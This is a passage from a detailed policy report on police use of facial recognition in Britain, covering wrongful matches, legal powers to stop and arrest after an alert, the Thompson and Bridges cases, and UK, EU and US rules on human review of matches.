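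*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the data protection regulator's audits also found that retrospective use complied less well with data protection rules than live use did. In the earlier audit to which South Wales police replied, the regulator made ten recommendations on retrospective searches and five on live deployments. One possible reason is that live cameras attract protesters, journalists and lawsuits, while retrospective searches happen out of public view.

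### Why the known cases do not give an error rate

CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States in recent years. In Britain, two solicitors told Wilding that they were working on further claims. To calculate a useful error rate, we would have to divide such numbers by the number of arrests that followed a match, which the available figures do not include. Dividing by the number of searches would produce a tiny and meaningless percentage, because many searches never lead to an arrest.

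The count of errors is also incomplete. Choudhury found out about the search only because he complained, and other people may never learn why police came to their door. Missing search logs make such cases harder to trace.

The cases that come to light are also unusual because the people wrongly matched were far from the crime, which made their innocence relatively easy to prove. Choudhury was more than 100 miles away, Dillon more than 300 and Lipps more than 1,000. A wrongly matched person who lives two streets from a burglary and was at home alone that evening has no such proof, and living nearby might even seem to corroborate the match.

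## Is a match enough to justify a stop, search or arrest?

For a match to justify an arrest, the officer must have good enough grounds to think that the passer-by is the person on the watchlist, and the reason for the watchlist entry must give the police the power to arrest them. Facial recognition helps only with identity. It gives the police no power that they would lack if they had learned who the person was in some other way.

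Police can arrest someone wanted on a warrant, but they have no general power to hold a missing adult who doesn't want to go home, even if the software has identified that person correctly.

### Why the person is on the list

Holgate and Farbey set out the categories of people the Met may put on a watchlist. These are the main categories, with the power of arrest each gives under the law of England and Wales.

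| Reason for listing | What a correct match tells the officer | Power to arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted by a court on a warrant | A court has ordered this person's arrest | Yes, if the warrant is still in force |
| Suspected of an offence | Colleagues suspect this person | Yes, if the suspicion is reasonable and an arrest is necessary |
| Subject to a court order | This person has to obey the order | Only with grounds to suspect a breach |
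| Past terrorism conviction, at some security operations | This person has a conviction | Not for the conviction alone |
| Missing, vulnerable or a victim of serious crime | This person may need help | None from the listing itself |

When someone is on a watchlist because of a court order, the camera's location can affect whether a match is evidence of a breach. The Met may list people whom a court has banned from a transport site, and a correct match there could provide most of the evidence that they broke the ban. Some bans have exceptions, so the officer would still have to ask whether one applied. If a court has forbidden a man to contact his former partner, a match may show only that he was in a public place.

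Suspects raise a different problem because the suspicion was often formed by someone other than the officer in the street. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the RUC* (1996), the House of Lords held that an arresting officer may rely on what colleagues said at a briefing, but that an order to arrest is not enough on its own. A watchlist entry that explains why the police suspect someone of a particular burglary therefore gives the officer more to act on than a name with a red label.

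### Conversation, search and arrest

A police officer needs no special power to walk up to someone and talk to them, and the person is free to walk away. In *Rice v Connolly* (1966), the High Court quashed the conviction of a man who had refused to give officers his full name and address, holding that people have no general legal duty to answer police questions. An officer also may not hold someone back merely to question them. In *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), the court ruled that a policewoman had acted unlawfully when she took a woman by the arm to question her.

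Most responses to alerts begin with officers talking to the person, who is free to leave but may not realize it when facing several officers in uniform. The officers at Romford who led a schoolboy away by the wrists did more than talk to him, so they needed a legal power to detain him.

Section 1 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) lets an officer detain someone briefly to search for stolen goods, weapons and certain other items. The Home Office's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) – Code A* (2023) requires the officer both to genuinely suspect that the person is carrying such an item and to have objective reasons that would lead a reasonable person to the same conclusion.

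A match rarely meets this test, because officers must suspect that the person is carrying the item. Someone wanted for a burglary last year is not especially likely to have the stolen watch in his pocket today. Code A also bars officers from using a known previous conviction as a reason to search, unless they have a description of someone suspected of carrying an item. A match would help much more if recent intelligence suggested that the listed person carried a knife.

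Officers must not search someone they have no power to search, even if the person agrees. A person's refusal to answer questions cannot give officers grounds for a search, but a satisfactory answer can remove grounds they already had.

Under Section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer may arrest someone without a warrant if they reasonably suspect the person of an offence and reasonably believe arrest is necessary. The permitted reasons include finding out the person's name, preventing injury, allowing a prompt and effective investigation, and stopping the person from disappearing. Solicitors Journal's *Necessity to arrest* describes suspicion as a fairly low hurdle and necessity as a much higher one.

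A match mainly helps establish grounds for suspicion. If the person proves who they are and offers to attend an interview, the officer may have those grounds but no need to arrest them.

Arrest on a warrant is simpler because a court has already authorized it, and the necessity test in Section 24 applies only to arrests without a warrant. But a warrant does not cover a lookalike, so officers who arrest the wrong person would have to justify the arrest another way, for instance by showing that they reasonably suspected that person of an offence and that the arrest was necessary.

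### Refusing to give a name or fingerprints

Refusing to give a name is not usually an offence. Green and Black Cross' *Your rights and mobile fingerprinting*, a guide by an activist legal support group, describes an exception for people whom an officer reasonably believes to have behaved antisocially. Triggering an alert is not antisocial behaviour. But if the officer already suspects the person of an offence, a refusal can make it necessary to arrest them to find out their name.

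The rules on fingerprints are similar. Under Section 61 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer in the street may take a person's fingerprints without consent only if the officer reasonably suspects them of an offence and either cannot readily find out their name or has reasonable grounds to doubt the name they gave. The officer must explain the reason and the legal power before taking the prints. The Act allows reasonable force if these conditions are met, but otherwise the person can refuse.

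According to Green and Black Cross, a mobile scanner should return a result within two minutes, and the police do not keep the scan. Agreeing to a scan may be the quickest way for someone wrongly stopped to end the encounter, but the officer cannot insist on one just because it would be convenient.

These conditions apply to fingerprints but not to photographs of faces. This matters for the Met's trial of mobile facial recognition, which Privacy International (2026), a campaign group, highlighted in November. An officer without grounds to take someone's fingerprints might be able to identify them by photographing their face instead. Human rights and data protection law would still apply, but the officer would not have to meet the test in Section 61.

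### The stop of Shaun Thompson

The alert near London Bridge in February 2024 came from the watchlist entry for Shaun Thompson's brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after an allegation of grievous bodily harm. Shaun Thompson was the alleged victim.

The officers doubted the match but may still have had reasonable suspicion. In 1969 the Privy Council described suspicion as a state of conjecture where proof is lacking. An officer can therefore reasonably suspect a man while thinking he is probably the wrong one. The officers could also question Thompson without any suspicion, as long as he was free to leave.

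The threat to arrest Thompson when he declined to give his fingerprints is harder to justify. Declining was not an offence, so the threat had a legal basis only if officers still had grounds to think he was his brother or to suspect him of an offence. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Thompson says his bank cards and passport were not enough to convince them. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* reports that officers also inspected him for scars and tattoos.

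The judges' account is shorter and does not make clear whether the threat came before or after Thompson showed his identification. A threat made before he showed it would be much easier to defend.

A rough calculation shows how much an officer's doubts can lower the chance that a match is correct. According to figures in the judgment, 2.1 per cent of the Met's alerts between 1 January and 10 September 2024 were false, so an officer who knew only that there had been an alert could put the chance of a correct match at about 98 per cent. If officers doubted one in ten correct matches and eight in ten false ones, an officer with doubts should put the chance at about 85 per cent, which is still ample for suspicion.

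Now suppose the person produces a passport in another name, and that 70 per cent of innocent people could do this but only 1 per cent of wanted people. The chance that the person is wanted falls to about 8 per cent. The figures for doubts and passports are invented, but they show how officers could start with reasonable suspicion and lose it during the stop.

No court has ruled on whether the officers acted lawfully. Thompson originally claimed that the policy then in force did not sufficiently limit who could go on a watchlist or where the police could use the cameras. In December 2024, the parties agreed to withdraw that part of the case on terms that included a payment to him. Big Brother Watch describes the payment as a response to his claim for damages, but it does not establish that the stop was unlawful.

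### What the High Court decided

The April 2026 ruling concerned the policy the Met adopted in September 2024, about seven months after the stop. Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch argued that this policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The European Convention on Human Rights allows the police to interfere with privacy, free expression or peaceful assembly only under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

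The judges, Holgate and Farbey, dismissed the claim. The policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in certain security operations, and where specific intelligence suggests that someone on a watchlist will be there. It also limits who can go on each watchlist and where police can place the cameras. The judges found these limits clear enough, unlike those the Court of Appeal criticized in the South Wales case in 2020.

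The claimants relied on Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, who estimated that the policy let the Met use the cameras in 85 per cent of its area. The judges refused to admit his reports. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the test is whether clear rules constrain how officers use a power, and that the power's breadth alone does not decide the matter. A policy could therefore allow cameras across most of London and still pass this test.

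The claimants did not ask the judges to decide whether the policy was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justified the intrusion. On the legal blog Inforrm, William Page of Birmingham Law School lists other questions the ruling left open, including whether cameras might end up disproportionately in areas with many ethnic minority residents.

No one asked the judges whether the law itself, and not just the Met's policy, requires more than an alert to justify an arrest, search or detention. The ruling therefore gives the Met a strong answer to the claim that its policy is too vague, but it does not help an officer justify a particular stop.

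The legal action led to some changes. The Met accepted that parts of its old policy were unclear and could seem more permissive than it intended. According to Big Brother Watch, the new policy removed broad watchlist categories covering victims, people at risk of harm and associates of listed people. But the Met can still list vulnerable people and victims of serious crime, only if it has specific intelligence about where they will be.

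Thompson announced on the day of the ruling that he had decided to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the case.

### Correct matches with outdated entries

In two of the eight correct matches in the London trials, the police found the right person for the wrong reason. One person's case had already been dealt with, and the other person said theirs had been too. The second person was arrested for a lesser offence, which may have been lawful, but the watchlist entry was not the reason for the arrest.

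Whether an officer can lawfully act on an outdated entry depends on the power they use. For an arrest without a warrant, the courts consider what the officer reasonably suspected at the time, so relying on a list that appears to be current may be enough. This protects the officer but gives little protection to the person arrested. But a warrant that a court has withdrawn no longer authorizes an arrest, even if the officer sincerely believes it does.

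Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met had reused watchlists, citing two lists for different places that were exactly the same size. According to Inforrm, the judges accepted that this might have happened but treated it as a complaint about how the Met applied its policy, which was outside the case. The longer a force uses a list without updating it, the more warrants and court orders on it will have expired.

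The same problem could affect immigration enforcement, which need not involve a crime. In The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warns that people could be wrongly flagged because of mistaken records. A correct match would then lead officers to someone who had the right to be in the country, and comparing the faces more carefully would not reveal the error in the record.

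### American law on stops and arrests

American police also need different grounds for a stop and an arrest. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), officers have been able to stop someone briefly if they can point to specific facts that make them reasonably suspect a crime. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard.

Several US Supreme Court rulings address problems similar to that of a watchlist alert. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the court held that police could stop a man based on another department's "wanted" flyer, provided that the department had reasonable suspicion when it issued the flyer. By the same reasoning, police could rely on a watchlist entry to stop someone only if the colleague who added that person had grounds for suspicion.

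*Kansas v. Glover* (2020) is a good parallel for suspicion based on a person's presumed identity. A deputy checked a truck's number plate, learned that the owner's licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck on the assumption that the owner was driving. The court upheld the stop but added that contrary evidence could remove the suspicion, for example if the owner was in his sixties and the driver looked about 25. An adjudicator who notices a large age difference between the two pictures has the same kind of evidence.

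American courts also excuse some mistakes about identity. In *Hill v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of a man whom officers found in a suspect's flat and mistook for the suspect, even though he showed identification in his own name. He fitted the suspect's description, and the judges noted that false identification is not uncommon. An American court might therefore give less weight to a passport like Thompson's, although being in a suspect's home is much stronger evidence than resembling the suspect in the street.

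A case about a number plate camera suggests that police need more than an unconfirmed machine match to stop someone. In San Francisco, the camera misread one digit of Denise Green's plate and identified her car as stolen. Officers stopped her at gunpoint without checking the plate. In 2014 a federal appeals court allowed her lawsuit to go ahead, and nobody in the case disputed that an unconfirmed camera reading was not enough to justify a stop. Faces are much harder to check than number plates, however. An officer can tell whether the camera was right by reading the plate correctly, but two officers can study the same pair of faces and disagree.

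In the United States, *Hiibel v. Sixth Judicial District Court* (2004) allows states to make it an offence to refuse to give a name during a lawful stop. A bad match could therefore undermine both the stop and the demand for a name.

The best-known American rulings on facial recognition concern retrospective searches. In *People v. Reyes* (2020), a New York trial judge accepted matches as a tool for finding suspects but not as evidence of identity at trial. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court gave a robbery defendant the right to information about the software that had led police to him, including its error rates. Neither ruling settles whether a live alert alone can justify a stop.

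In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court also considered an arrest based on an outdated record. Officers had arrested a man on a warrant that had been recalled five months earlier but was still in a neighbouring county's database, and they found drugs and a gun. The court let prosecutors use this evidence because the mistake was negligent and isolated. A defendant found through an outdated watchlist might therefore have difficulty keeping the evidence out of court, unless the police had been reckless or the errors were systematic.

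### Is a match better than a description?

Officers lawfully act on information much less precise than a good facial recognition match. Suppose police are looking for a man in a red jacket, and one passer-by in 200 fits the description. Among 10,000 people, about 50 would fit, so even if the suspect was one of them, an officer who stopped one of the 50 at random would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding him. By the Met's own count, about 98 per cent of its alerts were correct in the period that includes Thompson's stop. It would be odd to let officers act on the description but not on the alert.

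The comparison slightly understates the value of descriptions, because officers often receive them minutes after a crime and close to where it happened. A man in a red jacket running from a burgled house is much more suspicious than one in a crowd of shoppers. A live alert usually lacks this context, since the camera may find someone miles from the crime and months later.

The 98 per cent is also an average, and an officer does not know whether the alert in front of them is typical. Thompson's resemblance to his brother made his alert much less reliable than most, and the software did not show the officers this. Reliability also varies between deployments. In National Physical Laboratory tests cited by Holgate and Farbey, with the threshold set at 0.6, the software falsely flagged about one face in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people, but one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000.

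Alerts are still worth considering despite this uncertainty, because an officer can't be sure that a witness is right either. An officer can ask a witness how well they saw the suspect's face, but to check an alert, the officer has to compare the pictures and, if they make a stop, take the person's answers and documents seriously.

How reliable a match has to be depends on the power the officer wants to use. Courts avoid setting percentages, but the American federal judges C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed for a 1982 article put reasonable suspicion at roughly 30 per cent and probable cause at about 45 per cent, on average. In the London trials, 36 per cent of the completed stops were correct. By those judges' standards, an accepted match would have been barely enough for a stop and not enough for an arrest.

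Another objection is that an alert is not evidence that someone is doing anything wrong now. This matters little when the police want to arrest someone for a past offence, but it is a strong argument against a search. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court considered an anonymous tip that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Officers found a gun on him, but the court ruled the search unlawful because the tip, though it correctly identified him, gave them no reliable reason to think he was breaking the law.

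At the accuracy the Met now reports, an officer who has checked a match and believes it is correct should usually have enough to suspect that this is the listed person. If that person is wanted on a current warrant, the officer may need little more to make an arrest. The officer still needs evidence of a breach if the person is listed because of a court order. Once an officer has accepted a match, forces could make this clearer by showing why the person is on the list, which power that reason supports and when someone last checked the entry.

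## What does the law require of human review?

Under British law, an officer who arrests someone without a warrant must personally suspect them of an offence, so most arrests that follow an alert already depend on a person's judgement. But an officer can form a suspicion without comparing the two pictures carefully. Data protection law, equality law and police guidance set separate rules for human review, the check by a person that a law or policy requires before police act on a match. These rules differ on when police need a review, how many people must do it, what competence they need, what they must examine, and what happens if they fail.

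### Decisions that software may not take alone

Until recently the main British rule, section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018, barred the police from taking a "significant decision" based solely on automated processing unless a law required or authorised that decision. A decision was significant if it had an adverse legal effect on someone or otherwise significantly affected them. *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains "solely automated" as "without human intervention". On a literal reading, a force could comply by having anyone approve the software's answer.

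The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018 and its accompanying safeguards, and the new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under the amended 2018 Act, a decision is solely automated if it is taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Police may now let software take many significant decisions, provided they tell the person affected, hear any objections, and let that person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

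Facial recognition is still subject to a stricter rule because the Act classes biometric data used to identify someone as sensitive. A significant decision based even partly on such data may not be solely automated unless the person has given explicit consent or a law requires or authorises the decision. Walking past a sign about the cameras is not explicit consent. The old ban therefore still applies to face matches almost unchanged, with the word "meaningful" as the main difference.

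The amended Act also lets police delay human review in some cases, such as when the usual safeguards would hamper an investigation. A force can then make an automated decision first and have a person reconsider it as soon as reasonably practicable. This exception does not lift the ban on automated decisions based on sensitive data, so a force could not use it to arrest everyone the software flagged and check the images afterwards.

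An arrest is clearly a significant decision, but a stop may not be. A conversation that the person is free to leave has no legal effect, and a court would have to decide whether being approached by several officers in public is "similarly significant". If it is not, these rules require no human review before officers approach someone, and that protection depends on police guidance.

### What makes involvement meaningful

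The Act does not define meaningful human involvement. It names one factor to consider, the extent to which the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate things like a person's behaviour or reliability. This factor is little help with a facial recognition alert, because comparing faces identifies a person and does not evaluate them. Ministers can decide what counts as meaningful involvement by making regulations, which both Houses of Parliament would have to approve. They could rule out a check in which the officer never saw the watchlist picture, but they could also declare a very quick check to be enough.

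*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths on automated decisions, says review needs to be "more than a token gesture" and "timely, meaningful, and competent". European data protection regulators had set out a fuller test in guidelines adopted in 2018, under which the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

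Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and argued that its staff had checked the software's findings. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. The case concerned employment and the EU's general data protection rules, so it does not bind a British court dealing with the police. But it suggests that a police force would have to show what the reviewer saw, what training they had, and whether they could overrule the software.

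Records of past decisions would help show whether an officer's involvement is meaningful, but only to a limited extent. An officer who has accepted 100 alerts out of 100 may be approving them without checking, or may be carefully checking very accurate software. Planting false alerts in training would distinguish the two, and the results would be better evidence of meaningful involvement than a policy document that describes it.

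### The Surveillance Camera Code and police guidance

The Surveillance Camera Code, which the Home Secretary issues under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, used to have the plainest rule. The rule, as summarized in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, a 2019 High Court ruling, was that nobody should face adverse action without human intervention. The ruling mentions no number of reviewers or method of review.

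The government then shortened the Code. According to *Update to surveillance camera code* (2021), the new version took effect on 12 January 2022 and placed no additional burden on users. The requirements listed in BBC News' *New police CCTV use rules criticised as bare bones* mostly concern planning a deployment, such as following an authorisation process, considering the effect on protected groups and publishing the criteria for the watchlist. Police must have regard to the Code. Breaking it does not in itself make them liable, but a court may take the breach into account when deciding another matter.

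National police guidance is more specific about what the reviewer must examine. The College of Policing expects engagement officers to weigh the same subject, system and environmental factors as the Met policy does. It also says a force should know its "application accuracy", which combines the accuracy of the technology with that of the human decision. By that definition, a force needs evidence of how well its own officers judge alerts as well as a laboratory test of the software.

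The guidance is not legislation, and a force may depart from it for a good reason. A passer-by who was stopped after a careless adjudication could cite it in a complaint but would have to base a legal claim on some other law.

### The "human failsafe" in Bridges

The leading British case on human checking is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020). Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over two deployments of facial recognition in Cardiff. He argued, among other things, that the force had breached the public sector equality duty by never finding out whether its software was biased by race or sex. That duty, set out in the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to consider how their policies could affect different groups.

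Bridges had lost in the Divisional Court, where the judges called the use of the human eye "an important safeguard". They noted that the force took no action against anyone unless an officer had formed his own opinion that the faces matched. On appeal the police relied on this "human failsafe" again. Two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to decide to act on a match before the police stopped anyone.

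The Court of Appeal held that an officer's check was not enough to meet the equality duty. The duty concerns the process a public body follows before and during a policy, so a final check cannot replace the enquiries the force should have made. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying someone they have never seen before, and recalled the warnings that judges must give juries about identification evidence. Bridges had also complained that the force lacked information about its software, which an officer comparing two pictures would not provide.

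The force did have some figures from PC Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts from deployments between the 2017 Champions League final and June 2018 and saw no bias in them.

| | Alerts | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

The gap between men and women looks large. Edgell attributed it partly to two women on the watchlist whose faces were so generic that they matched many passers-by, a type of face the supplier calls a "lamb". He classed the people in 98 per cent of the true alerts and 98.5 per cent of the false ones as "white north European".

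The judges recognised that these percentages cannot show whether the software treated groups equally. If Black people accounted for 1 per cent of false alerts, that would be fair where 1 per cent of passers-by were Black, but very unfair where only 0.1 per cent were. The force could not know the proportion of passers-by who were Black, because it deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert. The judges did not blame the force for this, since deletion protects privacy, but it meant that the force had to test the software another way. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not release details of its training data. The judges found this understandable but did not accept it as an excuse for the force, because a public body cannot delegate its equality duty.

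The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Order* (2020) declares that South Wales Police breached the equality duty, that its use of facial recognition interfered with privacy without a sufficient legal basis, and that its data protection assessment was inadequate as a result. These declarations stated the law but did not ban the technology, and the force later resumed using it.

Human checks can still be useful under the judgment, but a police force cannot use them as a reason not to test its software for bias, because even a fair-minded reviewer passes that bias on.

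### What the government proposed in November 2026

British ministers now accept that police need clearer law. In December 2025 the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) asked the public 17 questions, including who should authorise a deployment and which databases police may search. None asked how officers should check a match, though the last question, on rules to guard against bias, left room for people to propose standards for reviewers. The document says that "a police officer decides whether to engage", but only to describe current practice.

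The government replied on 4 November 2026. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a statutory framework with "specific powers and obligations" for those who use the technology, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In the accompanying press release, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers promise independent testing for bias and a legal code of practice. They also plan a law restricting facial recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

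The press release contains no proposed rule on human review. It mentions this only in an endorsement by Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who expects the technology to make people safer "with a real police officer making the final decision a human one". EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the response also calls for sound science and continuing review, but this means review of the systems, not of individual matches.

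William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had asked for more. In his answer to the consultation, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, he urged the Home Office to "actively guard against the risk" of officers merely carrying out what an algorithm told them. In the same answer, *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation*, he argued that self-regulation and voluntary standards were not a reliable way to safeguard human rights. The present rules on adjudication are largely self-regulation, since police forces and the College of Policing have written most of them.

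Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plans on 17 November. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he notes that practice differed between forces in the live deployments he had recently observed. He lists seven questions the government had not answered, including what the Act and the code would each cover and whether the new body would have enough money. His list does not include how officers should check a match, although a code setting national operational standards could cover it.

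The legislation is to be part of a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when Webster made his statement. The code would be the natural place for a rule on review, because police could change it more easily than an Act as the evidence on reviewers improves. But a vague duty to have regard to the code would change little.

### The European Union's two-person rule

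The best-known numerical requirement is in the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to British police. Under Article 14(5), as reproduced by the compliance site Blue Note Logic, nobody may act on an identification by a remote biometric system unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, adds that one of the two may be the person operating the system, and that automatically logging their separate verifications can be sufficient.

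The two-reviewer requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A law must provide for the exemption, so a police force cannot exempt itself. But the exemption could remove the requirement in settings where a false match can lead to someone's arrest. In 2022, while governments were still negotiating the AI Act, Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reported that the latest draft extended the exemption from this "four-eye principle".

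Other parts of the Act still apply to an exempted force. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack or, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, finding suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. The European Commission's *Recital 35* allows police to start without approval in urgent cases, and Article 5 then gives them 24 hours to request approval. Police also may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output, regardless of how many reviewers national law requires.

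This ban covers only systems that identify people remotely, in real time, in publicly accessible spaces and for law enforcement, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. Retrospective searches come under Article 26, which forbids adverse legal decisions based solely on a match. It also generally requires police to get approval within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect from evidence directly linked to the offence. For both live and retrospective systems, the article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained and properly supported people.

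Article 5 of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Articles 14 and 26 were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this class of system. As of December 2026, therefore, EU police need outside approval for live facial recognition, but the Act does not yet require them to have two people check an alert.

### American rules on examiners and corroboration

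The United States has no national law on the subject. Washington State's 2020 law requires "meaningful human review" of decisions that have legal effects on people, and unlike the British Act it defines the term. One or more trained people with the authority to alter the decision must review it. Their training must cover the software's limits and how to interpret its results. Police in the state may use live facial recognition only with a warrant, in an emergency, or in a court-approved search for missing or dead people. They may not treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause.

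Virginia's 2022 law focuses more on what happens after the review. When police apply for a search or arrest warrant, they must establish probable cause without citing a match, even one that an examiner has confirmed. A defendant may still use a match as evidence of innocence. An operator who breaks the force's facial recognition policy commits a misdemeanour. Virginia is unusual in punishing individuals who misuse the system.

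Detroit requires both multiple reviewers and independent evidence. Under a policy the city's police adopted in 2019, a second examiner and then a supervisor must agree with a match before an investigator receives it. Officers still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. A search had produced an old photograph of her, and the victim then picked her out of a photo lineup. The 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit added the requirement for independent evidence before a lineup or an arrest, which would have addressed Woodruff's case more directly than a fourth reviewer. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

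### A three-second glance

The table sets out what five of the rules would require if an officer glanced at an alert on their phone for three seconds, pressed "accept" and walked over to the passer-by.

| | When | How many people | Competence | What they must examine | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data Protection Act | Before a significant decision, such as an arrest | At least one | Not specified | Not specified, but involvement must be meaningful | Enforcement notice, fine or compensation |
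| College of Policing guidance | Before approaching anyone | One, with an operator's help if needed | Trained officer | Both pictures and other possible causes of the alert | No direct penalty |
| EU Article 14(5), from December 2027 | Before any action on a match | Two, unless a law exempts police | Competence, training and authority | The identification, separately | Fines, if the country allows them for public bodies |
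| Washington State | Before a decision with legal effects | One or more | Training and authority to alter the decision | Not specified | A match alone cannot justify an arrest |
| Detroit | Before a lead goes to investigators, and again before an arrest | Two examiners and a supervisor | Trained examiners | The faces, then independent evidence | Court enforcement of the settlement |

The glance would clearly satisfy the old wording of the Surveillance Camera Code, because a human intervened. It would probably satisfy Washington's definition of human review if the officer was trained and free to reject the match. Police there would still need a warrant to use the live camera, unless one of the exceptions applied.

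Under the British Act, the rule on human involvement may not apply if the officer only talks to the passer-by. If the officer makes an arrest at once, their involvement has to be meaningful, which can't be judged by time alone. Super-recognizers judged faces very accurately after seeing them for two seconds, so a gifted officer who looked at both pictures might have made a real decision. An officer who had seen only the passer-by's face, or who accepted whatever the phone displayed, would not have made one. No British court seems to have ruled on the point.

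The glance does not meet the College's guidance unless the officer had already considered what else might have caused the alert. Three seconds is hardly long enough to compare two faces and also consider whether the watchlist photograph is out of date or the crowd is blocking the camera.

A three-second check by one officer on a phone plainly fails the EU's two-person rule, unless a national law has exempted the police. But a colleague could satisfy the rule by glancing at the same phone for another three seconds and pressing the same button, and the log would then contain two separate verifications. It is much easier to confirm that two people reviewed a match than that they looked properly, and two people who study the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes.

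Detroit's rules cover retrospective searches, so the nearest equivalent to an officer acting on a live alert is a detective who opens a search result on a phone and leaves to make an arrest. The detective would break the rules however long they had looked at the result, because looking longer does not produce independent evidence. A similar rule for live alerts would have to be different, since officers rarely have time to collect other evidence before the stop. The rule could still apply between the stop and the arrest, when the officer can ask for documents and check whether a warrant is in force.

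### Can required review make a bad system respectable?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests people do badly. The rules then give the public a false sense of security and let an agency keep using a poor system because a person is nominally in charge of it.

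Lower thresholds send reviewers more false matches, but British police lobbied for them in retrospective searches and defended them by promising human review, which gives Green's argument some support. South Wales Police made a similar defence in Bridges, relying on its officers' judgement rather than on knowledge about its software.

People usually defend human review by saying that it makes somebody answerable. Bridges could not find out how the software had been trained, because the manufacturer kept that confidential, but a named officer who accepted a match can be questioned in court about what they saw. If nobody made a decision, a person who was wrongly arrested has no reasoning to challenge and may be told only that the computer produced a match.

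This is a good argument for keeping a human decision, but it depends on records. If Alvi Choudhury had never learned of the search that led to his arrest, he could not have challenged the officers who reviewed the match.

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Senior officers, not the officer who has three seconds to check a blurred picture, choose the threshold, the staffing and the position of the street team. A rule that covered only the officer's check would leave those decisions unexamined.

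Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the policy expects of them, and to submit that evidence to public scrutiny. The Bridges judgment already requires something comparable for the software, because a force must check for bias instead of assuming that an officer will catch it. The planned British code could extend this to the reviewers by requiring forces to test adjudicators on known true and false matches, under the time limits they face on the street, and to publish how many of each they accept.

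## How do police treat people who avoid the cameras or cover their faces?

Someone who turns back at the warning sign or pulls a scarf over their face usually triggers no alert, so officers have no match to review. If officers stop that person anyway, they are acting on the person's behaviour, so the rules on checking matches do not apply. Whether officers may detain or search the person depends partly on whether avoiding a camera is a good reason for suspicion.

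### Changing instructions in the London trials

Before the second Stratford deployment, in July 2018, police leaders told officers that turning back to avoid the cameras was "not an indicator of suspicion" in itself, because people have a right to privacy. But they then described people turning back as evidence that the cameras were disrupting crime. Fussey and Murray call this a mixed message. An officer told that the cameras drive criminals away could easily conclude that someone who turns back is a criminal.

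In Soho that December, officers were to consider stopping people who seemed to be avoiding the cameras "intentionally", and had to judge for themselves what counted. Very soon after the deployments, the police told the researchers that officers had stopped nobody for this reason. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch disputes that, saying officers in Leicester Square demanded identification from a young man who had put a scarf over his face in the cold, and made him late for work. The police may not have heard from every officer before they gave their account.

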